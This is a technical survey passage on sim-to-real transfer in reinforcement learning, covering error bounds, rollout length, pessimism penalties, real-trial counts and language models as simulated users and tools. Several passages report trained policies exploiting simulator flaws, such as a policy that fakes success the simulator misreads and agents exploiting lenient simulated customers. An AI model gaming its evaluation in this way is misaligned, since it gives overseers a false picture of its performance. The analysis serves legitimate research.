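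In both experiments, the new method used a different loss and also collected different data. The baseline saw only the initial, biased data in the first experiment and collected its own data by seeking reward in the second. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the data, which is how Dann and colleagues explain the second result. The target environment was a physics engine, so these tests don't measure transfer to a physical robot.

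### When the task will change

The remedies that ignore irrelevant detail depend on the designer knowing which details are irrelevant. Suppose the owner of the robot in Example A now wants it to move when the lamp is green and stand still when it is red. Because the robot needs one step to start or stop, it has to act on the next colour. In the lamp simulator the colour never changes, but the real lamp changes colour at every step. A policy trained in the simulator is therefore wrong at every step and earns 0 out of 100, so a simulator that caused no loss on the old task causes the largest possible loss on the new one.

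General accuracy protects against this, since a simulator that predicts whole runs correctly is right for every reward function. The counting result of Grimm and colleagues shows that general accuracy can also become necessary as tasks are added. Each new task can add value functions that the simulator has to get right, and once there are enough independent ones, only the true model gets them all right.

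In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. One can recover that model from the agent's choices, and it must be more accurate if the goals are longer or the agent is more reliable. If the agent learned only from a simulator, the simulator must also contain the information in that model.

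Likelihood also has practical advantages. A designer can compute it from recordings before choosing a policy or a reward, and it doesn't change when the policy does. Value-aware losses depend on value estimates that keep changing during training and may be wrong. Wei and colleagues add that, in principle, learning from single transitions keeps all the information the best possible learner would need, provided the learner also tracks how uncertain the model is, which is rarely feasible.

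Task-focused simulators can still serve more than one task if the designer trains them on many. Wei and colleagues describe a study in which Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 80 control tasks. Its simulator learned to predict rewards, values and its own compressed description of the next state, without reconstructing the full state. Larger versions earned higher returns. When the researchers trained the agent further on new tasks, it did almost twice as well as an agent that started from scratch, but the new tasks still required more training data. A few recordings in which the lamp changed colour would be enough to correct the simulator for the robot with the lamp, but the designer would have to know that the lamp now matters.

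## Choosing how long to run the simulator and how hard to optimise against it

After choosing a simulator, a designer can still decide how many steps each simulated run lasts before a learned estimate of future return takes over, and how freely training can optimise for simulated return. Shortening the runs or restricting the optimisation limits the damage from simulator error, but it also lowers return where the simulator is right.

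### Planning with a shorter horizon

The simplest way to rely less on long simulated runs is to discount later rewards more heavily in training than the task itself does. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, bound the policy loss that results. Take the 100-step effective horizon of Example A, and let h be the shorter horizon that the designer plans with. Suppose the designer knows the rewards and estimates the transitions from n trials of each state-action pair. With 95% confidence, the policy loss is at most

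(100 − h) + 2h² × √(log(40 × S × A × N)/(2n))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some transition probabilities. The 100 − h is the most that ignoring later rewards can cost. The rest bounds the loss from estimation error, and it grows at least with the square of h.

Because of N, a shorter planning horizon also guards against overfitting. At h = 1 only the immediate reward counts, so if no two actions tie, the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. At longer horizons the optimal policy depends on the transitions, and more policies could be optimal, up to nearly all of them. With a long horizon and little data, training has many policies to choose from, and some will look good by luck.

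With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, so N can be at most 1,024, and the table uses that value at every horizon.

| Trials per state-action pair | Horizon with the lowest bound | Loss bound at that horizon | Loss bound at the full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 95 | 522 (vacuous) |
| 100,000 | 30 | 85 | 165 (vacuous) |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 52 | 52 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 17 | 17 |

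Shortening the horizon can make a vacuous bound informative, but the bound is still loose. Whenever the best horizon h is below 100, the bound at that h is 100 − h/2, which is more than half the maximum return.

Shortening the horizon barely lowers the loss bound if the simulator's error is fixed at ε_P = 0.005. With correct rewards, we can replace the estimation term with twice Lobel and Parr's bound at horizon h. The loss bound is then 66.2 points at the full horizon and falls to a minimum of 65.3 at h of about 83.

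In experiments, shorter horizons helped much more than these bounds suggest. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated a simulator of each from 5 to 50 short runs. The task's discount factor was 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning was below 0.65 on average, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best discount factor rose with more data. Random environments probably favour short horizons because the effect of one action on later states fades quickly, unlike in a task where a robot can fall and be unable to get up.

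The designer can choose the planning horizon by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and scoring the policy on the rest. In the same environments, this came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size. The scores can be biased when the held-out part is small, because a simulator estimated from few samples looks less random than the real system.

A short horizon works poorly when the reward comes late. In Example B, a planner that looks 20 steps ahead finds no reward until step 31. Many methods therefore simulate a few steps and then add an estimate of the return from the state reached.

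### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each simulated run from a state that the real system visited under an earlier policy. The new policy then acts in the simulator for k steps. They call this a branched rollout, and they use many short runs from many real states instead of a few long runs from the start of the task.

Their bounds use two errors. Let ε_data be the simulator's average TV error on the states that the earlier policy visits, taken at the worst time step. Let ε_shift be the largest TV distance between the two policies' choices of action in any state. If the whole run is simulated, the new policy's real return is below its simulated return by at most

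2γ(ε_data + 2ε_shift)/(1 − γ)² + 4ε_shift/(1 − γ)

for rewards of size at most 1. With branched rollouts, after collecting terms, the shortfall is at most

2 × [γᵏ ε_shift/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_shift/(1 − γ) + k(ε_data + 2ε_shift)/(1 − γ)]

The γᵏ term accounts for the loss from starting in the earlier policy's states, and it shrinks as the new policy acts for longer. The k term accounts for the loss from simulating. In Example A, each additional simulated step lowers the γᵏ term in the brackets by at most 100 × ε_shift and raises the k term by at least 200 × ε_shift. Even if the simulator is perfect on the recorded states, the bound is therefore lowest at k = 0, which means not using the simulator at all.

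The cause is the 2ε_shift in the k term. The proof assumes nothing about how well the simulator generalises, so it treats the simulator as completely wrong wherever the new policy departs from the old one. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a simulator on one policy's data and measuring its error as the policy changed. The error grew with the change, but more slowly when the simulator had more training data. They then replaced the worst-case assumption with ε_new, the simulator's error on the new policy's own states:

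2 × [γᵏ ε_shift/(1 − γ)² + k ε_new/(1 − γ)]

Now another simulated step lowers the bound as long as γᵏ × ε_shift is greater than ε_new. The next table shows Example A with the invented errors ε_data = 0.0001, ε_shift = 0.002 and ε_new = 0.0005.

| Simulated steps k | Worst-case bound | Bound with measured generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| 15 | 47.5 | 35.9 |
| 138 | 124 (vacuous) | 23.8 |
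| 500 | 411 (vacuous) | 50.3 |

The best k is 138 here, but the designer shouldn't take a number like this literally, because Janner and colleagues measured generalisation with the simulator's training loss and the KL divergence between policies, and neither converts exactly into the TV distances in the theorem.

The derivation also has a gap. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* that it treats every state at a given time as the end of a single branch that started k steps earlier. In the actual algorithm, the simulated states at any time come from branches that started anywhere from one to k steps earlier. The case k = 0 isn't meaningful, since it produces no simulated data to train on.

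Their corrected bound holds for k of 1 or more. In Example A, it multiplies ε_data by 198 when k = 1, by about 1,480 when k = 15, and by almost 10,000 when the run never ends. The part that comes only from the policy change no longer shrinks with k, so this bound is always lowest at k = 1. It is again a worst case and does not account for measured generalisation. A formula for the best k that included both the correction and measured generalisation would still have to balance the same two errors.

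The algorithm that Janner and colleagues built on this analysis performed far better than its guarantee. On a simulated four-legged robot, its performance after 300,000 real steps matched that of a standard method without a simulator after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but a constant k of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but produced worse policies than shorter rollouts did, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's returns in the simulator and in the target environment were highly correlated, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited the simulator's errors.

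### When a perfect simulator fails

These results suggest that rollouts should be short because simulator errors compound. If compounding error were the only problem, a method that uses short rollouts should do better as its simulator improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. The methods they studied train from a fixed set of recordings and subtract a penalty from the reward where the simulator is uncertain. With the true dynamics, the penalty is zero everywhere, so the methods become identical.

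With the true dynamics, a leading method's score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one hopping data set and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one walking data set, on a scale where about 100 is expert performance. The score dropped by more than 80% on five of nine data sets but hardly changed on two, so Sims and colleagues' own results are milder than their claim that existing methods "completely fail".

The cause is the way short rollouts use value estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the program's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Training repeatedly adjusts it towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step:

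Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The last state of a rollout appears in this rule only as s′. Its value affects the estimates for earlier states, but the rule corrects that value only if the state also occurs before the last step of another rollout. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if rollouts can reach it on their last step but never sooner, whatever the policy. The estimate at such a state can be wrong by any amount. Training favours actions with high estimates, so it steers the policy towards the states whose values are most overestimated.

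In Example A, an error of 50 points at the end of a 5-step rollout adds 0.99⁵ × 50 = 47.5 points to the estimate at its start. Errors in the estimates then cause further errors. On one walking data set, the estimates grew beyond ten billion, although rewards averaged about 4 per step both in the learned simulator and under the true dynamics. Estimates that large would require rewards of around 100 million per step, so exploitation of the simulator can't explain them.

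Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a small task where a point moves around a plane. The rollouts lasted 10 steps, the task lasted 30, and the dynamics were exact. The trained policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When they filled in the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the policy succeeded.

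Their practical remedy trains a group of value estimates and uses the lowest one at each next state. The estimates disagree most at states whose values training never updates, so taking the lowest removes most of the overestimation. With the true dynamics, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine data sets.

In the bounds, this failure is part of the optimiser's shortfall δ. The evaluation gap is zero when the simulator is exact, so the whole policy loss comes from training that doesn't find a good policy in the simulator. Guarantees that set δ to zero therefore exclude this failure. The failure is also worse with fixed recordings. Janner and colleagues keep collecting real data, so a policy that heads for an overrated state will usually visit it, and the new data will correct the estimate.

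### How many steps to simulate

Long rollouts are another remedy, because discounting shrinks the error at their end. The 50-point error above adds 6.7 points to the first estimate after 200 steps, and only 0.3 after 500. But long rollouts also give the simulator's own errors more time to build up.

We can find the break-even point with the overlap argument. Suppose the rewards are right and the value estimate at the end of a rollout is off by b points, wherever the rollout ends. In the worst case, another simulated step adds 100 × γᵏ⁺¹ × ε_P × (1 − ε_P)ᵏ to the error of the first estimate, and removes γᵏ × (1 − γ) × b. It therefore pays to continue if

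b > γ ε_P/(1 − γ)² × (1 − ε_P)ᵏ

At the start of a rollout, the right-hand side equals the simulation lemma's bound on the evaluation gap. With ε_P = 0.001, simulating helps if the value estimate is off by more than 9.9 points.

| Simulated steps | Largest error if b = 50 | Largest error if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 34.1 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 14.7 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

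Rollouts should be long when the value estimate is worse than the simulator and short when it is better. An intermediate length is best only if the errors vary between states, for example because the simulator is accurate near recorded states and poor elsewhere.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests long rollouts with fixed recordings. Its method, NEUBAY, applies no penalty for uncertainty. It trains 100 simulators on the same recordings and picks one at random for each rollout. The rollout stops when the simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. In most 1,000-step tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

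Cutting these rollouts short made the policies much worse. On 12 standard walking, running and hopping data sets, the average score was 80.1 with the cut-off at the largest disagreement in the recordings, 45.1 with it at the 99th percentile, and 22.5 with it at the 90th. The shorter rollouts produced value estimates far above the policies' actual returns, as in the experiments by Sims and colleagues.

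Rollouts this long worked only because the researchers had also dealt with compounding error. Layer normalisation, which earlier kept learned simulators from exploding, limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. If that limit is M, the prediction after n steps is at most n × M from its starting point, so the error can't keep growing geometrically. But predictions can stay within this limit and still be wrong. For example, a simulated robot can be upright when the real one has fallen, so NEUBAY also needs its cut-off.

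The two studies show that compounding error is only one reason why methods with learned simulators fail. Short rollouts can fail even when the simulator has no error. Long rollouts fail when errors explode, but designers can prevent this, at least in these benchmark tasks. However, Sims and colleagues note that learned simulators are highly accurate on these benchmarks, so the value problem may matter less for a physical robot than these results suggest. The NEUBAY researchers also tuned two settings for each data set by testing policies in the target environment, which a designer with only recordings can't do. In mazes, where data were narrow and contact was frequent, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best rival that used a simulator.

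### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Rollout length affects how errors build up, but training still favours behaviour that the simulator overrates. The usual way to reduce this effect is pessimism, which means lowering the reward wherever the simulator may be wrong. The exact equation for the gap between simulated and real return gives the size of the reduction.

Suppose the rewards are right, and let u(s, a) be a number that is at least as large as the TV distance between the real and simulated next states at each state-action pair. By the version of the equation that uses the simulated occupancy, an error at a pair raises the simulated return by at most γ/(1 − γ) × u(s, a) per visit. Train the policy on the reward

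R(s, a) − λ u(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ)

and call its return in the simulator V_pen(π). The subtraction covers the largest possible overestimate, so V_pen(π) is never above the real value V(π). This holds for every policy, including the one that training picks.

The penalised return isn't arbitrarily low either. It is below the real value by at most 2λ/(1 − γ) times the average of u along the policy's simulated path. Now let π_pen be the policy that training finds, with a shortfall of δ in the penalised simulator. For any other policy π,

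V(π_pen) ≥ V(π) − 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (average u on π's simulated path) − δ

The right-hand side depends only on the comparison policy's path. The bound holds wherever the chosen policy goes, because the penalty already lowers that policy's simulated return. This removes C_chosen, the coverage constant that training tends to make large. If the recordings cover the best policy well and u is small along its path, the loss is small.

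The stumbling robot example shows both the protection and its drawback. There, u is 0.5 while the robot stumbles and 0 otherwise. We can add a third, quick gait that earns 1 per walking step and starts to stumble on 1% of steps.

| Gait | Simulated value | Real value | Penalised value, λ = 99 | Penalised value, λ = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Quick | 98.4 | 91.7 | 18.6 | 90.4 |
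| Lunging | 92.8 | 70.0 | −263 | 57.3 |

With the full penalty, training picks the careful gait, which really earns almost 12 points less than the quick gait. Most of this loss comes from not knowing how much an error can lower the return. The full penalty is set as if a wrong transition can lower it by 100 points. If the designer knows that a stumble lowers it by at most 10 points, λ falls to 9.9 and training picks the quick gait, while every penalised value is still below the real one.

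The guarantee holds only if u is a true upper bound on the error. Designers rarely have one, so methods such as MOPO estimate u from a group of learned simulators. Some use the spread of the simulators' predictions. MOReL, another early method, instead ends the run with a large penalty once the predictions differ too much. Disagreement is easy to compute, but it doesn't bound the error, because simulators trained on the same recordings can share a fault and make the same wrong prediction.

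It is also unclear why these penalties work. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty tended to be larger at states where their group of value estimates disagreed more, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 on three data sets. They argue that the penalties helped mostly by accident, because they kept the policy away from edge-of-reach states. The correlations are suggestive at most, but the same methods fail with the true dynamics, which is stronger evidence.

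In the NEUBAY experiments, adding a penalty to the method left the average score on the 12 data sets near 80 when the penalty was small, but the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On one hopping data set, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the paper's smallest example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, and every recording is of the first, which gives an average reward of 0.5. A strong penalty makes the agent stay with that option for ever, even if the other is better. An agent trained without a penalty tries the other option briefly, then keeps whichever is better. It loses a little if the untried option is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. Whether such a trial is acceptable depends on how much damage a bad one could do, so the penalty may be the better choice for an expensive robot.

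### Staying within what a trusted policy can do

A designer who already has a working policy can use it to limit a new one instead of estimating u. The earlier bounds on leaving a trusted policy measured how far the new policy had moved from it. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, argue against limiting this distance when the trusted policy is mediocre, because staying close to it preserves its faults. They instead limit the new policy to the trusted policy's support, the actions the trusted policy could produce in a given situation, however rarely.

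In their example, a robot arm has to reach a light bulb, but the simulator leaves out a barrier in the way. The trusted policy goes around the barrier but is slow and sometimes misses. Without a limit, training in the simulator produces a direct path that the barrier blocks. With a distance penalty, the arm keeps its slow detours and may pick up new faults. With a support limit, it can take the fastest of the detours that the trusted policy already takes.

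The method first trains a policy on real robot data. This policy turns random noise into an action, so different noise gives different actions in the same situation. The method then freezes this policy and trains a second, small policy in simulation to choose the noise. The second policy can therefore select only actions that the frozen policy can produce. The main version adds a small correction to the selected action, which improves precision but allows actions slightly outside that limit.

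Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, such as grasping, pouring and pushing, with a real multi-fingered hand. The trusted policies succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on average, the best rival method in 59.5%, and the new method in 89.9%. Training used only a success-or-failure reward and no further real trials.

A support limit only prevents actions that the trusted policy would never take. The new policy can still always take an action that the trusted one takes one time in a thousand, such as the false claims in Example B. The limit also applies only to single actions, so a sequence of familiar actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state.

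The support limit reduces the set of policies on which the simulator has to be right, but the simulator must still rank the policies in that set roughly in order of their real-world return. Pessimism requires a valid u instead of a correct ranking. The support limit suits a designer whose real data are varied and include both good and bad behaviour, and whose simulator is wrong mainly about things the trusted policy avoids, like the missing barrier.

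### Training in several simulators

A designer can also train one policy to do well on average across many simulators. Designers of robot controllers often do this by randomising friction, mass and other physical parameters. Exploiting an error that appears in only one simulator then does little to raise the average score, so training is less likely to produce a policy that exploits it.

The evaluation gap of a policy's average value across simulators is at most the average of the simulators' gaps, and it can be much smaller if some simulators are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Suppose a stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.1 per step in reality, 0.05 in one simulator and 0.6 in another. The lunging gait's real value is 70.0. Its simulated values are 56.0 and 92.8, and their average, 74.4, is closer to the real value than either. The careful gait has a higher average, 79.9,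 so training picks it.

Changing the 0.05 to 0.3 makes both simulators too optimistic. The lunging gait's predicted return is now 86.8 in one and 92.8 in the other, and the average of 89.8 is further from reality than the better simulator's 86.8. Training picks the lunging gait and loses about 10 points. Averaging improves on the best single simulator only when the mixture is closer to reality, which usually means that the simulators' errors fall on both sides of the truth. The designer has to know in advance whether they do, because averaging doesn't reveal it.

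Judging each policy by its worst simulator is safer than judging it by its average value across simulators. The designer picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. That policy's real value is at least its lowest simulated value, provided reality is no worse for it than the worst simulator. In the first pair above, the lowest values are 56.0 for the lunging gait and 79.9 for the careful one, so this rule picks the careful gait. The drawback, as with a large penalty, is that one very pessimistic simulator can rule out a good policy.

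A policy with memory benefits more from averaging over simulators than a policy without memory, because it can identify from its first steps which simulator it is in and adapt. It can do the same on the real system. NEUBAY trains its policy this way. Its average score on the 12 data sets was 65.9 with 5 simulators, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. More simulators helped, but they all had the same design and learned from the same recordings, so they can share errors. If none of them models the battery, for example, all of them will give the robot full power at the end of a long walk.

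## Testing the guarantee against real outcomes

Running the policy on the real system can expose an error that all the simulators share. A real trial uses the true dynamics and the true reward, so it measures the policy's value without assuming anything about the simulator. Real trials are expensive, so the designer needs to know how few are enough.

### How many real trials a policy needs

Suppose the designer in Example B fixes a policy, lets it handle n real requests and records the share that pass. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this share is off by e or more:

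Pr(error ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

To keep the error within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, n has to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 trials. Keeping it within 1 point takes more than 18,000. The trials have to be independent, come from the same mix of requests that the policy will face in use, and not have been used to train or choose the policy.

For Example A, 738 runs are also enough, because dividing the return by 100 puts it between 0 and 1. Stopping each run after 500 steps leaves out less than 1 point of return. The runs then take 369,000 steps in total, or about two hours of walking at 50 steps per second, plus the time to reset the robot.

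Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance of the outcomes. A normal approximation, which does, gives about 385 trials if the true pass rate is 50% and about 73 if it is 95%.

These trials measure only one policy, so they can't bound the policy loss on their own. Measuring 20 candidate gaits to within 5 points each, with 95% confidence in all 20 results together, takes 1,337 trials per gait, or 26,740 in total. The gait with the highest measured score is then at most 10 points worse than the best of the 20, but a gait outside the set may be far better.

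### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones. Suppose the designer starts a simulated trial in the same situation as each real one, and runs many more simulated trials from the same mix of situations. If the simulated pass rate is higher in the matched trials than overall, the real trials probably began in easier situations than average, so the designer should lower the real result:

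estimate = real pass rate − c × (simulated pass rate in matched trials − simulated pass rate overall)

Statisticians call the simulated outcome a control variate. For any c fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the difference in brackets averages zero. With the best c and enough extra simulated trials, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real pass rate alone, where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of a matched trial. The number of real trials needed is multiplied by the same factor. The next table assumes a pass rate of 50% in both settings.

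| Matched trials with the same outcome | ρ | Real trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 385 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 289 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 139 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 73 |

The saving depends on using a method that accounts for variance. With c = 0.8, a corrected outcome can range from −0.8 to 1, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require 2,391 real trials instead of 738. For a similar reason, Tangri and Calliess (2026) rejected this kind of correction for their deployment test in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. They considered subtracting the predictions of a cost model trained in the simulator, which can lower the variance but would triple the range of the test statistic. The wider range would weaken every test, even when the cost model was too poor to lower the variance much.

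Randomness in the outcomes limits the saving even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance of passing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A perfect simulator run once per request gives ρ = 0.64, which cuts the number of real trials needed by 41%. Running it many times per request and averaging the results raises ρ to 0.8 and the saving to 64%. If every request had the same 50% chance, ρ would be 0 and simulated trials wouldn't help.

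Studies of simulators usually report the correlation between simulated and real average scores across several policies, but this correlation can't replace ρ. Suppose three policies pass 20%, 50% and 80% of real requests, and a simulator reproduces these rates exactly but chooses at random which requests pass. The correlation across policies is 1, but ρ is 0 for each policy, so the designer still needs the full number of real trials.

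### Ranking policies and predicting their scores

A designer needs only the correct ranking of finished policies to choose among them, but also needs the top policy's score to decide whether it is good enough to use.

In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both for a simulator that generates video. ProWorld takes a robot arm's commands and predicts what several cameras will show and how the arm's readings, such as joint positions, will change. The policy bases its next commands on these predictions, so only the first observation is real. The researchers ran three policies on four manipulation tasks, on real robots and in ProWorld, and compared the 12 pairs of success rates. They did the same with two other simulators.

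| Simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The line that best fits ProWorld's results, in percentage points, is

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality therefore scores about 19% in ProWorld, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores about 84%. The simulator overestimates real success rates below about 58% and underestimates those above.

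Weak policies score too high partly because the generated video can turn a missed grasp into a successful lift. Recordings of successful demonstrations contain few examples of what happens after a miss, so the researchers added 71 hours of physics-simulator data, including many failures, to a training set of about 6,500 hours. Without the added data, a policy with 10% real success scored about 26% on the fitted line, but the correlation was already 0.93. The added data therefore improved the accuracy of weak policies' scores much more than it improved the ranking.

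Twelve pairs give only a rough estimate of a correlation. A standard 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld and 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos 3 Nano. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the pairs share policies and tasks.

A correlation that pools several tasks can also be high mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the average real success rates on four tasks are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the three policies are 5 points apart on each task. A simulator that gets each task's average right but reverses the order of the policies still has a correlation of 0.94 with the real success rates. A designer who wants the best policy for one task should check the ranking within that task.

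The ProWorld comparison used fixed policies that had not been trained in ProWorld. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers first used learned simulators to check or rank candidate actions and now also use them as training environments. Simulated and real success rates may agree less well for policies trained in the simulator, because training favours behaviour that the simulator overrates. Suppose the 12 real success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the simulated rates follow the fitted line with a correlation of 0.95. If we add one policy that has learned to miss in a way that the simulator shows as a lift, so that it scores 100% in simulation and 0% in reality, the correlation drops to 0.57. A designer who chose by simulated score would pick the new policy.

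A designer could use the fitted line to correct simulated scores, but the correction is valid only for policies like those used to fit the line. For example, it would give the policy that always misses a score above 100%. Repeating the real comparison during training, with the newest policies, is a more useful check. In the battle game, only real games revealed that the policy had learned to avoid fights.

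### Language models as simulated users

Evaluating an agent for Example B often takes a simulated customer as well as simulated tools. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version of the simulation lemma for conversations. Over H turns, with every reward between −R and R, the evaluation gap is at most

R × Σ (H − i) × δᵢ, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1

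Here δᵢ is the average L1 distance between the real and the simulated user's reply at turn i. The average is over the tested policy's conversations with real people, so measuring δᵢ requires new conversations for each policy.

If a ten-turn conversation has a reward of up to 1 per turn and each δᵢ is 0.02 (a TV distance of 0.01), the bound is 1.1, compared with a maximum return of 10. The fixed-length bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.45. The conversation bound is looser mainly because it allows negative rewards.

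Wang, Yuan and colleagues' training method scores only the last answer, as in Example B, so the gap grows linearly with the number of turns and is at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They emphasise quadratic growth, but that does not apply to their method.

For free text, δᵢ counts harmless rewording as error, as with tool replies, and nobody can estimate it accurately from a realistic number of conversations. So the theorem is more useful as a reason to make the simulated user more realistic. Simulated users that relied on prompting alone tended to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and agents learned to exploit this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated user on recorded human conversations, and the agents trained with it did better.

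*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested the same agent with real and simulated customers, using the same 165 airline and shop tasks and the same automatic grader. The real customers were 451 people in three separate groups, and each group worked through every task. Each of 31 language models also played the customer in every task. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so part of the 14-point difference may be luck, but most general-purpose models gave a higher success rate than people did.

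The simulated customers were easier to serve. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to change course quietly after the agent's mistakes, whereas people complained. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour gave lower success rates than people, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the task instructions.

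Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 gave much higher scores than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Subtracting the same amount from every rating therefore wouldn't correct them.

The benchmark's automatic reward had a different problem, which was that it didn't track people's judgements. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 failed or only partly successful. If the reward was 1 in 63.6% of conversations, people would have counted a similar share, about 68%, as successful. But the reward would disagree with people's judgements in nearly half of the conversations, and the correlation between them would be about −0.04. Using this reward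 as a control variate for people's judgements would therefore save almost no human trials.

The researchers suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. Designers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Prompting was not an easy substitute for human tests. Telling GPT-5-mini how people behave moved some features closer to human behaviour but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from both them and the simulators.

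Language is one such difference. Liu and colleagues cite results in which GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request but filled in the tool's fields in Chinese, which the tool couldn't accept. Simulated customers who write only in English would never trigger this error.

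### Language models as simulated tools

Each of the 400 samples in *EnvSimBench* gives a language model the exact state of a software environment, one tool call and the tool's code. The model must predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data, and a program compares the answer with the result of running the code. The benchmark tests each step separately, so errors can't accumulate.

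The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched off. When a call left the data unchanged, the models predicted the final state exactly in 99 to 100% of samples. When a call changed the data, they did so in 10 to 23%. Accuracy was 36 to 72% when the call made one change, and no model exceeded 4% when it made five.

The agent would not see many of these errors. When a sample had at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64% of the time. In Example B, the agent would see a correct confirmation while the simulated database held the wrong booking. The mistake might be found only at the final grade, or never if the same model does the grading.

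These figures don't translate directly into ε_P. Half of the samples have three to six changes, and a particular agent may rarely cause that many. Exact matching also counts harmless differences as errors, such as a timestamp that nobody could predict without running the code. But if only five steps of a task change the data and the model gets each right 23% of the time, the chance that all five are right is below one in a thousand. Lobel and Parr's bound would then be close to its maximum.

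*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with much higher accuracy, in which language models correctly predicted the next state about 99% of the time in structured text environments, including a household game. Those environments have compact states, and the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs for each one. Even 99% accuracy allows the 39-point error in Example B's pass rate calculated earlier.

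Training also helps on *EnvSimBench*, but not enough. A small model trained for the task got 45.3% of all samples exactly right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but its accuracy was also close to zero on samples with five or more changes. For tools that change data, it is safer to have the language model write the tool as a program and then run the program, as some systems in the survey by Li, Wang and colleagues do. The program can still contain mistakes, but the designer can test it, and it does the same thing every time.

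### Certificates for deployment

A certificate is a statement, with a confidence level, that a particular controller will meet a requirement. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, derive one from a function γ(x, u) that bounds the simulator's error. For every state x and control input u, γ must be at least as large as the difference between the average next states of a simple mathematical model and a more realistic system. Unlike ε_P, γ can be large in one region and small in another.

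To find it, they choose sample states so that every possible state is near one of them. At each sample state, they run the realistic system 1,000 times with every input and average the results. They then fit the lowest function that lies above all the measured differences, and add margins for sampling error and for the gaps between samples. Finally, they design a controller that works for any disturbance up to γ.

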